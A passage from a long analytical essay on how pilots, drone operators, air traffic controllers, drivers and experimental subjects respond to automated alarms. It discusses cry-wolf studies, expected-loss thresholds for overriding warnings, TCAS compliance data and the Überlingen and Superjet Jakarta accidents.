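The rule is simple, but near V1 the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide and start to stop the aircraft, as Inagaki explains in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). In his model, the alarm may be false, and the pilot may misunderstand what has happened, since a burst tyre and a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The pilot may also hesitate because they can't tell whether the alarm is true. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation.

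Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alarm and proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances.

The answer changes as the aircraft speeds up because the pilot has less time to think before V1. A typical airliner gains 3 to 6 knots per second, according to *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. An alarm 40 knots below V1 therefore leaves about 7 to 13 seconds, enough for a pilot to recognise some false alarms and still stop safely. An alarm 5 knots below V1 leaves one or two seconds, so a pilot who thinks for three may start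 braking too late.

Pilots do hesitate. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study cited by van Es, pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1, and in 35% of cases they took two seconds or more to react after the first call that something was wrong. In a later simulator study, average response times fell as speed increased but rose again close to V1.

van Es also examined 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The decision to stop was wrong in 51% of the cases up to 1993, when the industry introduced a training programme on the subject, and in 44% of the later ones. These judgements benefit from hindsight, and the sample leaves out take-offs that ended well, so the figures do not show how often pilots decide correctly.

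Inagaki concludes that the display has to change if the pilot is to keep authority throughout. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it in the second or two available. He proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that these messages worked better than the usual engine-failure caution. But with the better display alone, decisions were less accurate than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

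The proof covers only engine alarms, but in the cases after 1993 that van Es studied, 82% of the decisions to stop had other causes, such as burst tyres or wrong flap settings. He considers many of these harder for a crew to judge than an engine failure, because crews have few clear rules for them. A computer would also need reliable sensors and rules for these problems before it could take over the decision.

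The model also leaves out simple slips. Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* quotes a report on a flight from London Gatwick in June 2024. When the automatic "V1" call sounded, the first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then stopped the take-off, with about 700 metres of runway left. No alarm had sounded, and he could not explain what he had done.

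### Unknown odds, bystanders and luck

Critics can object that nobody knows the probabilities of rare events well enough for such calculations. The drone's base rate of 1% looks precise, but a company with a few hundred flights may have seen one dangerous flight or none. Errors in the model also matter. Sun and colleagues found that oversimplifying the model of how long a defective machine keeps running could raise costs by nearly 20%.

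The operator does not need an exact probability, only to know whether it is above or below the threshold. With the costs used here, obeying the warning is right as long as more than about one flight in 360 is dangerous, so the estimate of 1% could be three times too high without changing the decision. Overriding the warning after the calm reading leaves much less room for error, because it is right only if fewer than 1.4% of flights are dangerous. An operator who cannot tell 1% from 2% should turn back or look for stronger evidence.

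Another objection is that a calculation that counts only the price of the drone ignores people who never agreed to the risk, like those on the boat at Henley. Including their possible injuries in the cost partly answers this. If that raises the average cost of a crash from 100,000 to 1 million, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the calm reading no longer justifies continuing.

Comparing costs does not show whether the people at risk have consented. In medicine, the patient bears both the harm and the benefit of a treatment and can usually refuse it. But when a drone operator continues, the company saves a trip and a stranger may get hurt. It is better to set a limit on the risk to outsiders first, and then compare costs only between options within that limit. This would not always favour turning back, because the route home may pass over houses while the route to the next tower passes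 over empty fields.

A run of lucky overrides can look like good judgement. An operator who ignores five warnings, each with a 16% chance of being true, has a 42% chance of losing nothing. One who continues only after a calm reading has an 83% chance. Five overrides without a loss are therefore only about twice as likely for the careful operator as for the careless one. A single decision can also look better than it was because it turned out well. Van Es describes a captain at Frankfurt who stopped well after V1 because of a loud bang and violent vibration. A tyre had burst, and its pieces had hit the aircraft without damaging it. The aircraft came to rest on the runway, which showed that the runway was long enough, but not that the aircraft had been unsafe to fly.

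The remedy is to judge an override by what the operator knew at the time. The written reasons that Gaube and colleagues call for should therefore include the estimated risk, recorded before the outcome is known. Feedback can also help, but not always. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products with an alarm system. Telling the students after each decision whether they were right helped them make better use of a system that was more accurate than they were, but did not stop them from relying too much on a less accurate one.

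Drone operators get far less feedback than these students, who made 200 decisions with the system. Operators can learn more from each flight by checking how much charge was left at landing. A drone that lands with 2% of its battery left after an override was nearly lost, even if the company records the flight as a success.

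## How people respond to alarms that are often false

After many false alarms, many people in experiments tend to respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An operator who knew the probabilities and consequences could instead work out the best response to a warning and repeat it every time. The strength of the cry-wolf effect depends on how many alarms are true, whether people can check them and how busy they are. A study of air traffic controllers found no sign of the effect.

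### Answering all, some or none of the alarms

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects.

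Two years later, Getty and colleagues measured how fast people respond to warnings. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slow when only 25% were true.

Manzey and colleagues then tested a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 students, who ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while about six containers a minute passed an automatic quality check. A green light meant the container was good, and a red light was an alarm. The student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and the points counted towards a cash bonus.

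In every condition, the alarm system detected 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, so the positive predictive value ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Each student worked at one of the five levels, practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then received the true figures for the alarm. The last two columns of the table are calculated. "All or none" means answering every red light or ignoring every one, whichever is right more often.

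| Bad containers | Red lights that were true | Green lights that were correct | Correct responses to red lights, all or none | Correct responses to red lights, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 70% | 58% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | 70% | 58% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | 90% | 82% |

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they answered about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, and almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Nearly two thirds of the students either answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms, so most were not probability matching, although the averages look like it, at least when no more than 50% of the alarms were true. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and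 three answered nearly all.

All-or-none responses were thus far more common than in Bliss's experiment, perhaps partly because participants could not check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review in which Bliss compared several of his own studies. At most 12% of people gave all-or-none responses when they could check the alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

### Why matching loses value

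Without other information, a person can't tell which alarms are true, so answering 30% of them because 30% are true works less well than ignoring them all. A student who ignores every alarm at this level is right 70% of the time, while one who answers a random 30% is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. The students at this level who answered only some of their alarms answered 47% on average, which makes them right about 51% of the time. They could expect to earn about 0.05 points per alarm, compared with 0.8 for ignoring every alarm.

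Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise. This lost them a few points in the experiment, but it can do much more harm when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

For the drone with the warning light, 16% of the warnings were true, well above the 5% threshold for turning back. An operator who matched would turn back after 95 of the 590 warnings and fly on after the other 495, about 80 of which would be true. This would cost about 8.4 million in total, compared with 2.95 million for obeying every warning and 9.5 million for ignoring them all. Matching is therefore almost as bad as ignoring the alarm when alarms are seldom true but misses are expensive.

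The same comparison shows that the cry-wolf effect is not always a mistake. Missing a real problem and responding to a false alarm carried the same penalty for the students, so ignoring an alarm that was true 30% of the time earned the most points and left more time for arithmetic. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed more of the arithmetic task. A drone operator who ignored alarms in the same way would lose many drones. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm in plants and aircraft where misses are much worse than false alarms and operators cannot check whether an alarm is true.

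### Checking before deciding

Another 80 students did the same job but could also open a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was right. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. Checking was the most common response at every rate of true alarms up to 70%. Students mostly obeyed without checking only when 90% of the alarms were true.

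Students responded correctly to 98% of the alarms when only 10% were true, but to 87% when 90% were true, because they checked the unreliable alarm but trusted the reliable one. Checking took time, though. At the three lowest rates of true alarms, students completed about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

Manzey and colleagues had expected students to do little checking at either end of the range, since an alarm that is true 10% of the time leaves as little doubt as one that is true 90% of the time. But students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container while working hard to avoid a 10% risk of passing a bad one, even though either error lost them two points. The researchers suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made passing a bad container seem worse, or that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for following wrong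 advice than for ignoring correct advice.

In the third experiment, 60 students had to compare two readings instead of one, so each check took longer, about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Extra work had a stronger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. When 10% of the alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students at this level ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, students mostly obeyed without checking. Checking remained the main response only at 30% and 50%. A way to check alarms may therefore be of little help to an operator who is already busy, such as one flying a drone by hand among power lines.

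People can also check too much. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) had 125 students act as drone operators. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated aid reported whether four camera images contained a threat. The students could see either the tracking task or the images, but not both at once. Between 18% and 67% of the aid's alarms were true, depending on the group, and nobody told the students these figures.

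A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points. In trials where students looked at the images, they earned about 4 fewer points for tracking. In the middle group, 46% of the alarms were true, so ignoring every alarm would earn 0.54 × 5 = 2.7 points on average, while checking would earn about 1 point after the loss in tracking. Schuler calculated that checking was not worthwhile for any of the groups.

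In the first 25 trials, the groups nevertheless checked 63% to 85% of their alarms. By the last 25, the range had fallen to 40% to 65%. Students slowly learned to ignore more alarms if theirs was the least reliable, and to obey more if theirs was the most reliable. The 4-point loss from checking is uncertain, because the students chose when to check, and those who checked often may have been worse at tracking anyway.

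The tasks in all five experiments were easier than a real operator's. Participants responded to an alarm by clicking or pulling a trigger, and checking always revealed whether there was a real problem. Real responses usually take more work, and Manzey and colleagues say this difference may have led them to overestimate how readily people obey alarms that are mostly true.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

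Software alerts air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close to each other, but it is often wrong. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed flight tracks from around the time of 495 such alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that 47% of 497 alerts from five facilities were false.

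Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later. Either result would have suggested that false alerts made controllers careless. Centres with more false alerts did have more unanswered alerts, but nothing suggested that the unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

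That last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the traffic all the time, so they have usually begun to check a conflict before the software reports it. Their situation resembles the Berlin experiment with the heat image, except that their traffic display is always open. Counting unanswered alerts would be misleading here. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but adds that many of them were very brief.

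The alerts were also true more often than many of those in the laboratory. Between 42% and 72% of them were true, and Getty's participants still responded quickly when 39% of their alarms were true. The study therefore provides little evidence about alarms that are true 10% or 20% of the time. With only five facilities to compare, it could also have missed a small effect.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 were false. In 258 cases, there was only one aircraft or none. The system had combined radar and satellite-based position reports badly and treated a single aircraft as two.

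Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed it. Nineteen also said false alerts increased their workload. No incident occurred during the 11 months, perhaps because the controllers had other alerts that worked well and warned them earlier. But only two alerts were true, too few to tell whether the controllers who suppress alerts would miss a real conflict. The survey still suggests that some professionals stop checking when almost every alert is false.

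### Drivers and false warnings

Two experiments published in March 2026 tested false warnings on drivers. In the first, *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 people drove on a simulated motorway for about half an hour. Each driver received three warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching, with a request to make way. Two warnings were true, and a police car or ambulance passed about 18 seconds after each. The other was false, and came first for half of the drivers and second for the other half.

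In the study, drivers whose first warning was true delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers who received a false warning before their first true one. By the third warning, when everyone had experienced one true and one false warning, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. Spoken warnings also led to shorter delays (3.4 seconds) than dashboard warnings (5.4 seconds).

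A single false alarm can have a large effect on people who have no other experience of a system, and one true alarm can remove most of that effect. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than the order in which true and false alarms occur. An experiment with three warnings in half an hour cannot show how people respond after months of driving with the system.

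Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, used many more warnings. They showed 46 young drivers short dashcam clips, each with a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a car pulling out. The drivers pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In most of the clips in one block, three quick beeps sounded shortly before the hazard began, as it began, or a tenth of a second after. The beeps made responses faster whatever their timing. Beeps half a second early sped up responses most, but accuracy was about 3% lower than in the block without beeps. Leaving the beeps out of a fifth of the clips, which amounts to missing those hazards, did not stop drivers from using them in the rest.

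In a second experiment with 48 new drivers, half of the clips contained no hazard, so a beep could be a false alarm. The warning system was right in 80% of the clips for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with a beep than in a block without beeps. Song and Wolfe conclude that the drivers ignored the warnings at both levels of reliability.

For the 50% group, ignoring the beeps was the right choice, because a hazard was equally likely with or without one. The result for the 80% group is more surprising, because their beeps did carry information. But these drivers were watching closely and located about 93% of the hazards correctly, so a warning could hardly improve their accuracy. The task also differed from the first experiment, in which every clip had a hazard, so a beep meant only that it was time to answer. The drivers in the second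 experiment did hear the beeps, since they were quicker to report that a clip had been safe after a false alarm.

Song and Wolfe suspect that the number of false alarms matters as well as the rate. Their drivers heard at least 20 in a session, compared with eight or fewer in several simulator studies where people kept using imperfect warnings. They also cite research in which drivers lost less confidence in a warning when they could see a plausible reason for it. A nuisance alert about a pedestrian who stops at the kerb may therefore reduce confidence less than an alarm on an empty road.

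### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

Schuler also combined 22 earlier studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When the share of true alarms rose by 10 percentage points, the share that people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. The two shares are equal when about 70% of the alarms are true, and below that people check more alarms than they obey without checking. The 70% figure is approximate because the data on checking come from only three publications.

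Perfect probability matching would raise obedience by 10 points instead of 7. The average is fairly close to that, but it cannot show how many individuals match. In the first Berlin experiment, the average was similar even though most participants answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also reduce reliance, which is people's trust in the system when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, expected false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance. The Berlin results fit his view. In the first experiment, all students in the three groups with the fewest bad containers trusted the green light, although 50% to 90% of their red lights were false.

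That experiment was a weak test, however, because only the share of bad containers varied, so the students with the most false alarms also had the most accurate green lights. The green light's high accuracy could have hidden a slight increase in suspicion caused by the false alarms. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to settle this question.

A 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, which Schuler describes, tested false alarms and misses separately. One group's aid gave false alarms but never missed a problem, and another group's aid missed problems but never gave a false alarm. Both aids were right 60% of the time. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm aid also did worse at their tracking task than people with no aid. This is better evidence than the Berlin result,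 because people trusted the false-alarm aid's silence less even though it was always correct.

False alarms do not always harm the main task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, had student pilots perform a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less, but their flying improved. They may have spent less effort watching for aircraft because the alert seldom missed any.

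Reliance may also be the more fragile of the two. In the Berlin experiment with the heat image, students hardly ever checked green lights when 98% of them were correct, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct. In the fourth experiment, where students were busier, they checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were correct.

False alarms clearly reduce compliance, and in some tasks they also reduce reliance. Lower reliance can be useful. A drone operator who no longer trusts the battery alarm may check the gauge more often and notice a danger that the alarm misses, but will have less attention left for flying.

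### Obeying a wrong alarm

The number of alarms people answer is a poor measure of success. By that measure, the best performers in the first Berlin experiment would include the three students who answered nearly every alarm even though at least half were false. Of those three, the student with the least reliable alarms was wrong about nine out of ten.

A wrong warning does more harm when it also indicates a location. Song and Wolfe describe an earlier study in which a visual cue marked where a hazard supposedly was in road videos. Although the cue was right only half the time, drivers located the hazard faster when it was right. When it marked the wrong place, their accuracy fell drastically. The beeps in the 2026 experiment gave no location, which may be why false ones did so little harm.

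People also follow advice that is worse than their own judgement, as the students did in Wiczorek and Meyer's sorting task. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided student would be right about 80% of the time, yet an alarm system that was right only 70% of the time still influenced the students. Trust and self-confidence did not explain this well. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the system as a team-mate and shared the decisions with it, when they should have left them to whichever was more accurate.

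## Pilots who went against cockpit warnings

Airline pilots can die if they misjudge a warning, whereas students in an experiment lose only a few points. Flight recorders and ground radar have recorded many crews who obeyed automated warnings and many who did not, so these records are a good source of evidence on how professionals override them. Unlike a remote operator, however, a pilot aboard shares the danger. Indifference to that danger might explain why a remote operator ignores a warning, but it can hardly explain why a pilot does.

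### How TCAS resolves a conflict

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is an airliner's last protection when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to work out their distance, direction and altitude. If a collision could occur within about 20 to 48 seconds, a voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

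When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The logic avoids making the flight paths cross, so the higher aircraft normally climbs. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, states that the pilot has to switch off the autopilot, start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can increase the required speed to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

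Because of this coordination, flying opposite to an advisory is more dangerous than ignoring it. A pilot who stays level after a "climb" advisory still gains separation if the other aircraft descends, but a pilot who descends may follow the other aircraft down. US guidance quoted by the BFU lets a crew decline an advisory if the manoeuvre would be unsafe, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain of staying clear of it. A crew that declines becomes responsible for avoiding the collision.

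### How often pilots comply

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. About 65% were instructions to level off, and 23% to climb or descend.

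The researchers measured compliance in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed that the advisory required. The lenient method required only the change in vertical speed that a pilot could have achieved in those 8 seconds.

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
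| No response | counted as too weak | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The choice of method matters most for aircraft that are already climbing or descending. Suppose a pilot is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when a "climb" advisory sounds. After the permitted five seconds, the pilot pulls up with the expected force, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Three seconds later, the aircraft is climbing at about 450 feet per minute. The strict method requires at least 1,200 feet per minute, so it counts this response as too weak even though the pilot reacted as expected, while the lenient method counts the advisory as followed.

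An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when it should level off would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after the same 8 seconds. The strict method can count this as flying in the opposite direction, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the method overstates such responses. The lenient figures are therefore more informative about overrides. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also recommends the lenient method, and in 2025 planned to add it to the data it shares with participating airlines.

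Many of the advisories that the study counts as not followed are not overrides, because a pilot who responds weakly is still trying to obey. Cases where the pilot did not respond or did the opposite are closer to overrides. By the lenient method, these made up 27% of responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories, but 2% of responses to level-off advisories. Pilots told to level off usually just have to do so slightly earlier than planned, whereas climbing or descending takes them away from the altitude that the controller assigned.

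Some pilots in the 27% may simply have been slow, but the figures for 12 seconds suggest that most were not. In 41 cases, the pilot had not responded to a "climb" or "descend" advisory after 8 seconds, and the advisory was still active at 12 seconds. By then, 36 pilots had still not responded, 4 were moving the wrong way and 1 had responded weakly.

### Why pilots do not comply

The study did not examine the pilots' reasons, which radar data cannot show. A common explanation is that they could see the other aircraft and judged that it would miss them. Such judgments should occur mostly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. Yet by the strict method, pilots followed only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories above 29,000 feet. That method probably misses some adequate responses there as well, but the figure does not support the idea that non-compliance occurs mainly at low altitude.

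Poor training may be another reason pilots don't follow advisories. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a pilot survey, reports that about 5% of those involved in an event where the crew did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. A lack of recent training can therefore explain only a few cases. The content of the training may matter more. Training included advisories that require one aircraft to cross the other's altitude, which are among the more demanding, only about 30% of the time.

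Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that a training programme improved compliance in their experiment. The compliance rate depended on how compliance was defined. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied from start to finish in only 68% of the runs.

Compliance may also depend on whether the aircraft was climbing or descending before the advisory. By the lenient method, pilots followed 40% of "climb" advisories when they were already climbing and 25% when they were descending. They followed 37% of "descend" advisories when they were already descending and 43% when they were climbing. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance seems better when the advisory matches the current direction, but only their "climb" figures support this.

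Many level-off advisories are nuisance alerts. They typically occur when two aircraft are quickly approaching each other's altitude but are cleared to stop 1,000 feet apart. TCAS does not receive the clearances, so it warns of a collision that the crews were about to avoid. In a small sample of such encounters, climbing aircraft that followed a level-off advisory passed an average of 615 feet from the other aircraft. Those that the strict method classed as responding in the opposite direction passed farther away, at 872 feet on average, and most of their pilots had levelled off, but late. Frequent encounters like these could produce a cry-wolf effect, in which pilots come to distrust the advisories, although the study did not test for one.

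For "climb" and "descend" advisories, the results were the opposite. In close encounters, aircraft that followed the advisory passed about 450 feet above or below the other aircraft on average, compared with about 230 feet for those that moved in the opposite direction. These averages come from only 5 cases in which the aircraft followed the advisory and 10 in which it did the opposite, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

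A few crews never receive an advisory they could disobey. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes with TCAS in a mode that only announces traffic. The researchers think most of these crews selected the wrong mode by mistake. Another 1.4% of flights had no working TCAS.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested, as was usual on quiet nights. The visual conflict alert on his radar was off for maintenance, and the phone lines to neighbouring centres were down. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, and he noticed the conflict late.

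BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" |
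| 34 | | Pilot has switched off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent; controller does not hear it |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two planes died. The Boeing's crew had followed their advisory correctly. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no official duties on this flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second order interrupted them. When the stronger advisory sounded, the copilot repeated that it was to climb, again without effect.

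The captain had some reason to trust the controller, who had radar and had evidently seen the conflict. The second message seemed to confirm this, because the controller added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet. If so, descending would have taken the Tupolev safely below it. But the controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not yet show the Boeing's descent. He also gave the wrong direction, two o'clock instead of ten, so the captain searched on the wrong side.

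The crew therefore had a second source of information to compare with the warning, but it was out of date. They had spotted the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night lights alone do not reveal an aircraft's altitude. The navigator's remark that the Boeing was going to pass beneath them was a better clue and a reason to stop descending, but the crew did not act on it.

Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the most important fact, which was that a "climb" advisory meant the other crew had very probably just received "descend". According to BFU, the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not been active. The two advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its advisory.

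The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but listed the response to "climb, climb" under recommendations. The international rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. None of the crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, and the two pilots at the controls had never followed a real advisory.

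TCAS could not correct the mistake either. The version on board could reverse an advisory only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The designers included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended less than 100 feet apart in altitude, so neither crew received a reversal.

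Controllers have contradicted TCAS in cases besides the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes one involving an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 at about 7,000 feet. The controller was busy with another conflict and was too late in telling the 737 to descend. Seconds later, the ATR 72's pilot received a "descend" advisory and followed it, so both aircraft had instructions to descend.

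Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow an advisory whatever the controller said before, during or after it. In its current guidance, IATA repeats this rule and tells pilots to inform the controller immediately if an advisory takes them away from their clearance. TCAS 7.1, a later version that Europe has made mandatory, can detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together and reverse one of the advisories.

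The new rule removed the Tupolev crew's dilemma, but it has not made compliance routine. In the EUROCONTROL data, collected long after the change, pilots properly followed only about a third of "climb" and "descend" advisories, even by the lenient method. Without comparable figures from before 2002, we cannot tell how much the rule improved compliance. Airbus has since reduced the need for quick manual flying. Its safety magazine describes a function that uses the autopilot or its guidance display to help the crew follow the advisory.

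### A mountain and a suspected database error

On 9 May 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet near Jakarta rejected a warning for a reason of their own, whereas in the Überlingen collision a person had contradicted the warning. The new Russian airliner was on a demonstration flight, with a potential buyer in the cockpit. The captain asked to descend from 10,000 to 6,000 feet and fly a right-hand circle, and the controller agreed. According to the magazine Flying, a long conversation distracted the captain, who failed to change heading and unintentionally left the circle. The aircraft then headed for Mount Salak, which was covered in cloud.

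Airliners carry a terrain warning system that compares their position and flight path with a stored map of the ground. The Moscow Times' *Crew Blamed for Superjet Crash in Indonesia* reports the Indonesian investigators' account of a crash that killed all 45 people aboard. The system warned the crew to pull up because of terrain ahead 38 seconds before impact, then gave six "avoid terrain" warnings. The crew switched it off because they assumed that its database was faulty.

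Investigators had test pilots fly the same route in a simulator. *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012* reports that the aircraft could have avoided the mountain if the crew had begun the prescribed recovery within 24 seconds of the first warning. Because the test pilots knew what was coming, this finding does not show how quickly a surprised crew would have reacted. Still, 24 seconds is nearly five times as long as pilots have to react to a TCAS advisory.

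The crew assumed that the map was wrong, but they did not know of any error in it. The map could have been wrong, and a known error would have been a good reason to override the warning. *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) lists the crew's unfamiliarity with the mountains among the contributing factors, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the map against. They also could not see the slope through the cloud, which would have shown them their mistake.

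Even a strong suspicion would not have justified flying on. If the crew had been 95% sure that the map was wrong, they would still have been accepting a 5% chance of killing everyone aboard to avoid a short climb. They could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards. Switching off the system made matters worse, because continued warnings were evidence against a brief fault.

The controller's approval may have made 6,000 feet seem safe. His system listed the aircraft as a Sukhoi fighter, so he assumed it would use a military training area where such altitudes were normal. He was handling up to 14 aircraft without an assistant and had no system to alert him when an aircraft was dangerously low. Some fighters now climb away from the ground automatically if the pilot does not respond, but the Superjet depended on its crew to do so.

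### Keeping to a plan

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep to a plan after changed conditions have made it a bad one. It can occur without a conscious decision. People who have started a plan tend to look for information about how to complete it and pay less attention to signs that they should abandon it. Conditions may also change in small steps, none of which seems large enough to justify a new decision. A heavy workload makes the bias worse because reconsidering the plan takes attention that people are already using to carry it out.

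The Tupolev's crew fit this description. They had been worried about the approaching aircraft for more than a minute when the controller told them to descend, which seemed to settle the problem. The pilot was already pushing the controls forward when the "climb" advisory sounded. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not first told them to descend. The Superjet's crew fit the description less well, since they had left their planned circle without noticing. Distraction and a wrong explanation for the warning explain more of that accident.

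Landings offer much more data on plan continuation than collisions do. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path, at the correct speed and ready to land by a set height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Otherwise it is unstable, and most airlines require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews follow this rule in only about 3% of unstable approaches and continue the landing in the rest.

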